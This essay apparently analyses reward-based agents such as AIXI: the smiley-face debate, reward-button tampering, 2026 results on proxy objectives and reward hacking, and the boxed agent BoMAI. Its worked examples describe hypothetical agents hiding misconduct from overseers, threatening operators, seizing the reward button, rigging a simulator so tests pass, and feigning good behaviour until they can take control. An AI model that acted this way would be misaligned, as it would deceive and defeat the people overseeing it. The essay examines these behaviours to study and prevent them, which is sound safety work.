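The contradiction disappears if separate parts of the machine make plans and assign reward, as they do in Hibbard's own design. The recogniser comes from the simpler machines of the first stage, and the engineers then fix it in place. The planner may be able to tell a picture from a person, but it has no reason to correct the recogniser, because the recogniser's mistakes bring it more reward.

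Hibbard was right that a better recogniser makes fewer mistakes, but a planner that looks for high scores is in effect searching for the inputs on which the recogniser is wrong. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for such inputs and found images that image networks labelled with high confidence, although people could not recognise anything in them. Their result concerns the networks of that time and doesn't prove that every recogniser can be fooled this way, but it makes the tiny faces less far-fetched than Hibbard thought.

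Yudkowsky added in 2011 that even a perfect recogniser, which never mistook a picture for a person, would not be enough. If the network accepted only real, smiling human faces, the machine's best plan would be to turn all available matter into as many of them as possible.

Hibbard eventually gave up the proposal for a related reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he acknowledged that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He noted that Hutter's 2005 book had described the general problem with reinforcement learning. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, but considered it moot now that he had admitted what he called the true error.

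### AIXI with a smile counter

We can use AIXI to check how much it would help for the machine to understand what its designers want. Suppose the designers give it a camera and software that counts smiles, and use the count, scaled to between 0 and 1, as the reward. Making people happy is hard, and happiness doesn't always show on their faces, so this earns 0.7 of the possible reward. Showing the camera pictures of smiles earns 1. After long observation, AIXI assigns a 99% probability to the hypothesis that the designers installed the camera because they want people to be well.

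In AIXI's terms, this means that 99% of the remaining weight belongs to programs in which the designers want people to be well. In the other 1%, let us say, they really do just want pictures of smiles. The camera works in the same way in both cases, so the expected rewards are

- making people happy: 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.7
- showing pictures: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 1

The 99% does not affect either value. AIXI would show pictures to the camera whether it were 50% sure of the intention or certain of it. It has made no mistake about people, pictures or the designers, and it could accurately predict how disappointed the designers will be.

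Now suppose the designers switch the machine off with probability *p* if it shows pictures, and a machine that is off gets a reward of 0. The expected reward is then 1 − *p* for showing pictures and still 0.7 for making people happy, so AIXI makes people happy if *p* is greater than 0.3.

AIXI now behaves better when it understands its designers better, because *p* depends on its belief about their intention. Suppose designers who want people to be well would switch the machine off with probability 0.6, and designers who want pictures never would. If AIXI is 99% sure that its designers want people to be well, *p* is 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, and pictures are worth only 0.41. If it were 40% sure, *p* would be 0.24 and pictures would be worth 0.76, so it would show them.

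The same understanding also helps AIXI avoid getting caught. Suppose it can hide the pictures behind a curtain, which reduces its reward by 0.1, and it knows the designers well enough to tell that this would lower *p* to 0.1. The hidden pictures have an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is more than 0.7, so AIXI puts up the curtain. It uses its knowledge of what the designers want only to get reward, and whether this benefits them depends on what else the machine can do.

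### The paradox of a stupid superintelligence

Many people find stories like this absurd. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence includes the ability to work out what a speaker means in context. He mocked the idea of an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains that still causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. In a 2019 newspaper article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to thought experiments in which a superintelligent machine lacks humanlike common sense. She later gave a talk against what she called the myth of "dumb superintelligence".

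Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, turned this reaction into a detailed argument, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published a longer version. Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College in New York State, based his title on scenarios from two other writers. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI had written that a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness might find it easiest to rewire people so that they were happiest sitting quietly in jars. The psychologist Gary Marcus had imagined, in *The New Yorker*, a computer that puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore remarks that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, so it is odd to treat the same proposal from a machine as a sign of superintelligence.

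His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent machine knows that its own reasoning is fallible.
2. It has overwhelming evidence, including the protests of its programmers, that the dopamine plan results from an error in its design.
3. It carries out the plan regardless. Its builders must therefore have hard-wired it to treat its conclusions as correct whatever the evidence, which Loosemore calls the "doctrine of logical infallibility".
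4. This doctrine contradicts what the machine knows about itself.
5. A reasoning system with such a contradiction at its core would not work well enough to become superintelligent.

For the first step, Loosemore says the machine would know that its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries and that new information can overturn its beliefs. It would also know that its probabilities may contain errors, that its engineers may still be revising its reasoning engine, and that it has to cut its searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where it happened to stop. For the last step, he argues that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence about the dopamine drip has probably ignored evidence on other occasions since its "childhood". It is then hard to see how it learned enough to outwit humanity.

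Loosemore blames the scenarios on a type of design he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a machine represents things in the world with symbols that have clear meanings, combines them using logic, and has a separate goal system that calculates expected utility. His alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which large numbers of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The machine's motives would arise in the same way, so no single badly written goal could control its behaviour. He says there are no working general intelligences of the logical kind, while the world's roughly seven billion people are all examples of the swarm kind, though he concedes that nobody has built a complete artificial one.

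Loosemore also disagrees with Yudkowsky about checking the machine's plans. Yudkowsky had warned against imagining a ghost in the machine that reads the programmers' code and kindly corrects it. Loosemore replies that ordinary checking code could compare each plan with what the programmers say they want. Yudkowsky agreed this was a good idea, but worried that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains without consulting them first. He adds that efficiency need not be the machine's top priority.

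He has a point if the duty to ask is a separate rule that ranks above every other goal. AIXI cannot include such a rule, because it ranks actions by a single total. Its designers could only reward it for getting a "yes". It would then compare honest and dishonest ways of getting one, just as it compared people with pictures.

Loosemore ends optimistically. He expects that a logical machine would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as a swarm system in which the checking code has final control.

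### Replies from the genie's side

One of Loosemore's targets was a thought experiment by Muehlhauser and Helm. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, collect a set of consistent moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe forever. It is called the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. If people ask it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one experience. If they ask for the least human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If they ask it to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground, because their present desires conflict with one another.

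Muehlhauser and Helm trace these results to two properties of the genie. Its "superpower" lets it find efficient methods that nobody expected, and its "literalness" means that it recognises only precise specifications and violates what people feel to be common sense. Loosemore takes literalness to be what he calls the doctrine of infallibility. The wording partly supports his reading, because a genie that recognises only precise specifications sounds like one that fails to understand the rest. But Muehlhauser and Helm also write that common sense would not mediate a superoptimizer's pursuit of its goals, and this could be true even if the superoptimizer understood common sense perfectly. In a footnote they set aside agents that only maximise reward, which may hijack their own reward and never become superintelligent. Their genie is therefore not AIXI, since it has goals about the state of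 the world, but AIXI with a smile counter is just as literal.

Rob Bensinger had already answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in his essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013). His main concern was that programmers must write the machine's first goal when they don't fully understand human values and the machine understands them even less. Years later the machine may understand these values better than anyone, but the first goal still determines what it does with that understanding. The programmers must therefore start with a goal that makes the machine act on what it later learns about human values, and they don't know how to write one.

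In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this failure "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies its final goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. In his first example, a machine built to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the goal is to make people happy, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom grants that the machine may understand that nobody meant this. But its goal is to make people happy, so what the programmers meant matters to it only instrumentally. *p* plays the same part in the smile counter example.

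The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a similar answer in *Human Compatible* (2019) to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubted that a machine could subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replied that the machine may well be aware of them, but that they don't count as problems under its objective, because people left the things they value out of it. In 2014 he had noted that this happens in ordinary optimisation, where an optimiser will often push variables to extreme values if its objective doesn't depend on them.

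Loosemore defended his paper in the forum thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, which begins with a reader's answer, "No, it's not." The reader argues that the machine in Yudkowsky's scenario registers the protests and updates its beliefs to include the fact that its programmers now see the goal as a mistake. It goes ahead anyway because its actions depend on its goal, and nobody gave it the goal of doing what the programmers want. Another participant suggests that Loosemore has found "goal infallibility" and mislabelled it. The machine can be uncertain about every fact and method and still have no way to conclude that its goal is wrong.

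A third participant distinguishes a machine that does something stupid because it thinks the action is right from one that knows the action is stupid and does it anyway. Loosemore answers that he had meant something very close to the second. He agrees that certain planning mechanisms would produce the behaviour in the scenarios, but argues that such mechanisms produce incoherent behaviour all the time, so a machine that relied on them would never learn enough about the world to become dangerous. This claim is weaker than the one in his paper, because it is about what such a machine could become and no longer requires the machine to contradict itself.

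### Knowing what people mean and acting on it

In this dispute, "common sense" can mean knowing what people mean, including what they forgot to say. It can also mean wanting to act on that knowledge, and so serving the purpose of an instruction when its wording doesn't match. A good employee has both, and most people would say that an employee who is missing either one lacks common sense.

Hibbard's example of a lawyer shows that someone can understand the purpose of a rule without acting on it. A lawyer who exploits a loophole usually knows well what the law was for, and this knowledge helps the lawyer find the loophole and predict how a court will react.

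Hibbard, Pinker, Mitchell and Loosemore are right that a machine able to outwit people must have a good grasp of what they mean, because it has to predict them. A scenario that depends on a superintelligence sincerely mistaking a smiley for a person is therefore a poor one. But Bostrom, Bensinger and Russell are right that predicting what somebody wants, however well, doesn't make the predictor want it too. AIXI's two expected rewards are a simple example of this.

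The possibility of a literal-minded machine doesn't settle how likely people are to build one, because whether a machine's goal stays fixed depends on its architecture. In the forum thread, the reader who compared the machine's goal to its code argued that the goal would stay fixed because programs execute their code. Another participant correctly replied that an unstable program executes its code too.

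### What AIXI proves against Loosemore

On a strict reading of Loosemore's paper, AIXI isn't a counterexample to his argument. He says that a machine must know about its own fallibility "unless" it has infinite resources and infinite access to all possible universes, which is a fair description of AIXI. He sets this case aside as fantasy.

The smile-counter calculation needs none of this and is simple enough for a pocket calculator. Suppose a small, finite planner estimates a 20% chance that its plan to show pictures will fail and earn nothing. Showing pictures is then worth 0.8, still more than the 0.7 for making people happy. If the planner raises its estimate to 35%, showing pictures is worth only 0.65, so it makes people happy instead. It takes full account of its own fallibility, but only as far as this affects the reward.

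The planner's beliefs are consistent, because a plan can bring the most reward even if the designers did not intend it. The planner would contradict itself only if it also believed that the designers intended the plan, and it does not need that belief to maximise reward.

Loosemore's argument does work against a different machine. Suppose the goal is to bring about whatever the programmers mean by "happiness", and the machine uses its growing understanding of them to judge whether it has succeeded. The programmers' protests are then evidence that the dopamine drip fails to meet the goal. A machine that ignored them would be bad at pursuing its objective, and Loosemore could reasonably doubt that it was superintelligent. His disagreement with Bensinger therefore depends on how the goal is specified. More intelligence helps the machine do what the programmers meant if the goal refers to a concept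 it keeps learning about, but with a fixed detector, such as the smile counter, it only raises the detector's score.

AIXI also counts against Loosemore's claim that such a machine could never grow up, though less strongly. AIXI drops any program that predicts a percept wrongly, whatever the designers think of the reward, so it can learn as much about physics and people with the smile counter as with a perfect reward. It also abandons any intermediate plan that stops working, because a failed plan brings less reward. A bad final goal therefore need not spread errors through the machine's other beliefs, contrary to what Loosemore assumes. But AIXI's competence comes from unlimited computation, and it never has to develop from a simple machine into a clever one. It shows that an excellent learner with a foolish objective is coherent, but not that engineers could build one or that the methods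 which succeed in practice would produce one.

AIXI does have something like a doctrine of infallibility. It takes its prior as given, and a dogmatic prior can keep it idle forever, which could make it ineffective in the way Loosemore expects. With a better prior it would be more effective, and so it would show the camera more pictures.

His own alternative, swarm relaxation, isn't proven safe either. People are his only examples of it at a human level, and many people carry on with their plans even when they understand that others object. Language models are also closer to his swarm than to his logical machines, but they need separate treatment.

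### Two formal results from 2026

The examples so far show that a fixed objective can go wrong. Two papers from 2026 try to prove something more general.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a designer whose true preferences give every possible outcome a score between −1 and 1. An agent receives a proxy for these preferences, learns exactly how its environment works, and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The objective is "consequentialist" in that it scores only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about. In one example, a coding agent runs the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

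To define a catastrophe, they compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with random control software falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random *goal* rearranges the world in pursuit of it, which is likely to be far worse. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*† somewhere between these two levels. The main theorem says how much information about the true preferences *r*\* the proxy *r̂* must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

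$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left side is the information in bits. *V̄* is the average true score when a capable agent pursues the best goal that anyone could choose without knowing the designer's preferences or the environment, and *σ̄* is the standard deviation of that score. *d* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, applied here to two biased coins. *p* is the greatest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome if it tried. A small *p* means more information is needed, because the designer can't know which good outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to cover a great many.

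Suppose the threshold is 0.5, *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million. The divergence is then about 2.3 bits, and the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues have in mind terabytes for a single outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. The total becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes an enormous amount of information. They give reasons to expect such rarity in complex environments, but it is an input to the theorem, not a consequence of it.

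The theorem also assumes that the scores of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one future is good learns nothing about another that differs from it by a speck of dust. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group share a score, and scores are independent between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays large if outcomes in the same group are possible in the same environments. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

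The most important assumption for the dispute over common sense is that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent may then learn everything about the designer, but nothing it learns can improve the objective. Bensinger described this situation, and Loosemore thinks no competent engineer would create it. The theorem shows how harmful the situation can be, but not that it is unavoidable, and Marklund and colleagues recommend research on agents that, while working, keep learning what people want.

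Their third theorem is about weaker agents, which are penalised for moving far from a harmless starting policy. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy combined with some degree of limitation gives a better result than the starting policy. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". Together the theorems show that a little optimisation can help and that perfect optimisation can be catastrophic. The theorems do not show where the turning point lies, or that every gain in capability beyond it makes matters worse.

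*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts an economic model in which an employer can measure only part of an employee's work. An agent divides limited effort among several qualities, such as accuracy and politeness, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent gives some weight to the evaluation and some to what the designer values. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than the designer would like, or at best the same amount.

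The designer's loss can be modest. Suppose an agent divides its effort between two equally valuable qualities, only one of which is measured, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If the agent cares equally about the evaluation and the designer's real values, and the evaluation gives the measured quality its proper weight, the agent spends 80% of its effort on that quality instead of the 50% that would be best for the designer. The designer loses about 5% of the achievable value. Doubling the available effort leaves the split at 80 to 20 and improves both qualities, so in this example a more capable agent is better for the designer. The theorem excludes the extreme case of AIXI, which gives weight only to the evaluation.

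Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because every pair of tools can interact. If all pairs do interact, they count at least 55 qualities to check for 10 tools and at least 5,050 for 100. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would then cover at most about 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. They conclude that the distortion grows too, but this doesn't follow from their first result. In the square-root example with 100 equally valuable qualities, the loss is about 5% when the evaluation covers 50 of them and only 0.5% when it covers one, if the reward for each measured quality stays the same. With only one quality measured, the agent has little to gain by neglecting the other 99. The loss would be larger if the whole reward depended on that one quality.

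Wang and Huang claim only in the last part of their paper that greater capability itself makes things worse. They suppose that an agent can use some of its effort to make its work harder to evaluate. A weak agent needs all its effort for the work, but beyond some level of capability, extra work adds so little reward that the agent gains more by undermining the evaluation. They offer this threshold as a conjecture, because they have not shown in general that the advantage of undermining the evaluation keeps growing with capability.

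## A human operator with a reward button

The smile counter goes wrong because its designers finalise the detector before they know what the machine will find. Suppose they replace the camera and software with a person who watches AIXI and presses a button when she is satisfied. AIXI receives a reward of 1 when she presses the button and 0 on every other step.

This looks like a large improvement. The operator can tell a picture of a smile from a happy person. She can withhold the press when a plan has unforeseen side effects, and she can change her standards as she learns more, without anyone rewriting the code. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the hope that programmers who press the button whenever AIXI does something they like might get AIXI's own intelligence to solve the "value loading problem" of giving a machine the right goals. AIXI would work out what they want from the presses,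 so they would never have to write it down.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) explain the appeal of having operators reward an agent in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. If an agent learns to maximise reward, and its operators give high reward only for completed tasks, then it must learn to complete the task, whatever the task is. They add that this reasoning works in practice for weak agents but does not strictly hold, because nobody can guarantee that completing the task is the only way to get the reward.

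### Presses and satisfaction

AIXI's equation adds up presses. Suppose it can choose among four ways of getting them, with these results over a long run:

| What AIXI does | Steps with a satisfied operator | Steps with a press |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 60% | 60% |
| Work that hides its mistakes | 75% | 75% |
| Threats | 0% | 90% |
| A weight on the button | 0% | 100% |

AIXI ranks these options by the last column, so it puts a weight on the button. As with the smile counter, knowing what a press is meant to express does not change the ranking.

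Ranking by the middle column would not give the designers what they want either. It favours the work with hidden mistakes, because the operator is more satisfied when she doesn't know about them. An agent could also change what satisfies her. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent that earns reward for helping a person and then performs brain surgery on him so that the reward comes whether it helps or not. *Embedded Agency* calls this the human manipulation problem and gives the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. AIXI can act on the operator, as it could on the camera, because both are part of its environment.

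Programmers might try to protect the judge by building it into the agent. *Embedded Agency* considers a black box that issues the rewards, perhaps an intelligent program that works out which rewards people would want to give. But the rest of the agent would still gain by misleading the box or taking control of it, for the same reason that it gains by misleading the operator.

### What Hutter wrote about teachers and drugs

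In his 2005 book, Hutter himself warned that a clever enough agent might get more reward by playing on the psychology of the people who teach it, or by threatening them. He considered this a general social problem that successful AI would cause, not one specific to AIXI, since anything more intelligent than people can manipulate them. He is right about the capability, but an agent also needs a reason to manipulate people, and AIXI has one whenever manipulation brings more reward than honest work.

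In his 2012 overview, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain. Its reward combines its "well-being", such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from teachers. He lists questions about how the robot would behave in society and says that researchers must investigate some of them rigorously before anyone risks the experiment. He answers several with "likely yes" or "likely no", but he raises the possibility of manipulation without giving an answer. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he asks whether AIXI will manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward, and notes that most such questions are still open.

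Hutter expects many of the answers to depend on AIXI's upbringing. Upbringing affects what AIXI believes, because every lesson becomes part of its history. A teacher who never gives in to threats can convince AIXI that threats don't work on her, but her lessons change only its forecasts. Its goal is still to maximise the sum of its rewards, so she cannot teach it to reject a threat that would work.

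Hutter was more confident that AIXI would not hack its own reward system, which he compares to taking drugs. He answers "likely no", because an agent that did so would soon die and get little reward in the long term. Suppose AIXI has 1,000 steps left and would get 0.6 a step for honest work, or 600 in total. If it puts a weight on the button instead, it gets 1 a step, but nobody maintains a machine that does no useful work, so its battery runs out after 100 steps and it gets only 100. AIXI therefore keeps working, as he expects.

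Now suppose AIXI could spend the first 200 steps securing its own power supply, earning no reward, and then hold the button down for the remaining 800. Its total reward would be 800, which is more than 600. Because AIXI maximises long-term reward, it avoids hacking the reward carelessly, but it also has a reason to hack it after careful preparation.

### Securing the source of the reward

Daniel Dewey, then a researcher on the goals of very intelligent machines, built a general criticism on this in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that real-world reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Their operators have other goals and use reward to make the agents serve those goals. This works as long as serving the operators' goals is an agent's best source of reward. A sufficiently powerful agent can get more reward by altering its environment,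 whether or not the operators achieve their goals, and will then gain by stopping them from interfering with the source of the reward. Dewey concluded that such agents would often act in ways that conflict with people's goals, and instead proposed agents that learn what to value.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) restates the argument using a grizzly bear trained with fish. Once the bear understands where the fish come from, it has no reason to keep playing its trainer's games. Likewise, an AI that controls its own reward can get the maximum at every step, including the many steps when it would not have found a way to satisfy a human request. To keep doing so, it needs electricity, spare parts and freedom from human interference, which could lead it to seek control over much of the economy.

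Neither the electricity nor the control is valuable to the agent in itself. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar point about agents in general. Cohen and colleagues summarise his instrumental convergence thesis as the claim that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, meaning a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals.

When an agent acts on this incentive depends on its chance of success. While the operators can still switch it off, trying to seize the button could lose it all future reward, so earning reward honestly is the better plan. *Embedded Agency* therefore warns that a system may behave as intended during training while planning to take control after deployment. Years of good behaviour are weak evidence that an agent cares about its operators, since an agent waiting for its chance would behave the same way. *Superintelligent Agents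 Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that AI may not yet have the intelligence and means to overpower humanity, but considers it dangerous to rely on this lasting.

### Two explanations for the same rewards

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts at an earlier stage, with an agent that doesn't yet know what its reward depends on. The operators give it a large reward to show that something about the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what that is.

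At least two explanations will fit every reward AIXI has received. In the work explanation, the reward depends on the state of the world and arrives when the work is good. In the button explanation, the reward depends on the signal and arrives when the button is pressed. As long as the operator presses the button exactly when the work is good, both explanations predict the same rewards, so AIXI cannot tell them apart by doing more honest work.

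The work explanation and the button explanation make different predictions about cases that haven't happened yet, such as a press after bad work. Far more reward is available if the button explanation is true, so an agent that plans well has a reason to create such a case. It presses the button itself and the reward arrives, because the engineers wired the machine that way. The agent then rules out the work explanation, which predicted no reward, and its best plan from then on is to control the button.

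Evidence can count against only one side of this dispute, because the reward always reaches the agent as a signal, and so no observation can refute the idea that the signal is what matters. Cohen and colleagues say that the agent can never separate the message from what it refers to. Suppose the engineers add a camera that cancels any press the operator didn't make. The agent now gets nothing for pressing the button itself, which refutes the simple explanation that a press brings reward. But a slightly longer explanation survives, in which the reward arrives when the button is pressed and the camera approves, and this gives the agent a reason to tamper with the camera. Each further safeguard adds a step between the work and the reward, but the final step is still the agent receiving a number.

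The operators could also withhold all reward for a day whenever they catch the agent near the button. This teaches the agent what follows a failed attempt, but they cannot show it what follows a successful one, because they would then no longer decide the reward.

AIXI will consider the hypothesis that the button determines its reward, because its programs cover every computable hypothesis. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argue that this hypothesis will likely come to dominate AIXI's beliefs because it is true. If some policy would let AIXI take over the world and set its own reward to the maximum, AIXI would find that policy and carry it out. This outcome is not guaranteed, because an AIXI with a dogmatic prior might expect disaster from touching the button and never find out otherwise.

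### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left, earns a reward of 0.6 per step by honest work, and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the work explanation and 0.1 to the button explanation. It can test them by pressing the button itself for one step. If the work explanation is true, it receives no reward for that step and goes back to work. If the button explanation is true, it receives a reward of 1 and holds the button down from then on.

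| Plan | Total if the work explanation is true | Total if the button explanation is true | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Test, then choose | 599.4 | 1,000 | 639.5 |

The agent runs the test even though it assigns a 90% probability to failure. A failure loses 0.6 units of reward and a success gains 400, so the test is worthwhile if the probability of the button explanation is above about one in 670.

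Now suppose that, whichever explanation is true, there is a 10% chance that the operators catch the agent immediately after the test and switch it off for good. The expected total reward from testing falls to about 575, and the agent does better to keep working. In this example, testing is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 6%. Giving the agent ten times as many steps barely changes this threshold, because it then has more to lose as well as more to gain.

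Supervision therefore gives some protection against deliberate tests, but the agent can also learn from accidents. If the operator's sleeve brushes the button while the agent is doing bad work and the reward arrives anyway, the agent gets the same evidence a test would have given it, without losing or risking anything.

### Which assumptions are open to doubt

Cohen and colleagues present their conclusion as one that follows from a few assumptions. In plain words, these are:

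- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts accordingly.
- It has no strong initial bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
- A test that separates the explanations is cheap, whichever of them is true.
- If an agent has a rich enough set of actions and no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, the achievement is probably possible.
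- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

AIXI meets the assumptions about learning and planning by definition. Where it is installed determines whether it can run a test at little loss and whether a takeover is possible. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a popular summary of the paper, points out that the assumption about rich actions fails for an AI limited to a few restricted actions, but that internet access would open up many complex ones. It also suggests that people would find it no easier to win a contest over the reward than to beat AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, at Go. That comparison favours the machine, because people begin with control of the power supply and can act before the agent is strong, whereas Go players start on nearly equal terms.

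The assumption about bias is the easiest to doubt, because designers choose the agent's prior or its training. AIXI's universal prior helps them little, because a single successful test can outweigh any initial preference for one explanation over another. But designers willing to give up the universal prior can build in a preference for the explanation they intended, as with the agent in the next part of this section.

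Another objection is that systems trained with reward may not aim at reward at all. Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* includes this among its topics. The objection matters for language models but doesn't apply to AIXI, which aims at reward by definition.

In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded from the paper that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. The argument is hard to fault for AIXI in a world where it could seize the button and keep it. As a forecast about real machines, it depends on all six assumptions being true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26%.

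### An agent with nothing to gain outside its room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter had already worked on a solution in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Their design leaves the operator in charge of the reward and removes what the agent could gain by seizing power. They call the agent BoMAI, for "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence".

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with the operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The room has one door. If the operator presses the button to open it, the current episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step in that episode gets a reward of 0. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.

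Suppose an episode has 60 steps to go and BoMAI expects a reward of 0.6 from each. It could try to persuade the operator to go outside and seize control of something on its behalf. But opening the door would lose it an expected reward of 36, and nothing that happens outside could make up for this, because all the episode's rewards will have arrived by then and BoMAI doesn't count later ones. AIXI would compare the same loss with the rewards from hundreds of later steps under its own control.

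Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious because power over the outside world is of no use to it. They argue that this would remain true even if it became omniscient and knew how to take over, which makes BoMAI an exception to Omohundro's thesis. Its aims are no closer to its designers' than AIXI's are. It still maximises reward, but the room and the short episodes limit where it can seek that reward.

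BoMAI also has to learn about its environment without dangerous experiments, so it relies on a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode. The more BoMAI expects to learn from such an episode, the more likely it is to ask for one. When it chooses its own actions, it plans with its single most probable model of the world, whereas AIXI uses all its models, weighted by probability.

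### Keeping the agent's beliefs harmless

The sealed room makes outside power useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI must also believe this. The ambiguity between the message and what it refers to arises again here, because the rewards remain in the computer's memory after an episode. In one model of the world, BoMAI's reward is the number the operator entered, and in another it is whatever number the memory cell eventually holds. Both models fit the history perfectly if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. An agent that believed the memory model might trick the operator into leaving the room and starting a process that would later change the cell.

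Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the prior. Each world-model is a program with two stores of working memory, a limited one that it can use during an episode and an unlimited one that it can use only between episodes. A model with ℓ cells of limited memory has a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model in which the current rewards depend on events outside has to simulate those events during the episode, which should take extra cells. If β is 0.1 and the simulation needs 20 extra cells, the model starts with 10²⁰ times less weight, from this factor alone, than a model that doesn't need the simulation. As long as the two models predict the same percepts, no data will change the ratio of their weights.

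Roughly speaking, they call a world-model benign if the rewards of an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. Their safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0} P\big[\,\exists i_0\;\forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\ \text{is benign}\,\big]=1$$

Here *ν̂*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the most probable world-model at the start of episode *i*. A severe enough memory penalty brings the probability that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model as close to 1 as desired. Two further theorems show that the probability of calling in the mentor falls to zero, and that BoMAI's reward per episode eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's. Cohen and colleagues expect it to be vastly better, but label this as speculation.

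### What the proof assumes

The theorems about competence require BoMAI's hypotheses to include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Ensuring this takes an enormous set of hypotheses, so BoMAI is as impractical to run as other agents of this kind. The safety theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and it applies to a real room only if no information leaks out. Cohen and colleagues propose a room design that blocks all known ways for information to travel.

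The most specific assumption is that every sufficiently accurate world-model that is not benign needs more of the limited memory than a perfectly accurate model does. This seems plausible, because tracking the room and the outside world should take more memory than tracking the room alone. But no one has proved it, and a single compact exception could break the guarantee.

In their 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence for the assumption in ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard. For each task, they chose the smallest neural network among the entries that performed above the median, and measured it by its widest layer. Larger tasks tended to need larger networks. A task with 2 dimensions used a layer of 20 units, and one with 24 dimensions used 1,600. The trend is rough, since another task with 24 dimensions used only 400 and one with 3 dimensions used 8. The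 tasks differ in difficulty as well as size, whereas the assumption concerns one environment contained within another. Cohen and colleagues propose comparing such nested environments as the next step, and claim only that the assumption is testable.

The guarantee applies in the long run and gives no definite assurance about the early episodes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will soon learn that an open door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans about a world it never observes directly. The mentor could demonstrate this repeatedly. But the memory penalty may slow this learning, because the true model also needs memory, and a severe penalty favours simpler, wrong models until enough data outweighs it.

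### What the agent gives up

BoMAI cannot use the internet, move a robot or run a project that continues beyond the episode. It can propose a cancer treatment, but it receives its reward before anyone tries it on a patient, so the operator has to judge the proposal by what she can check inside the room.

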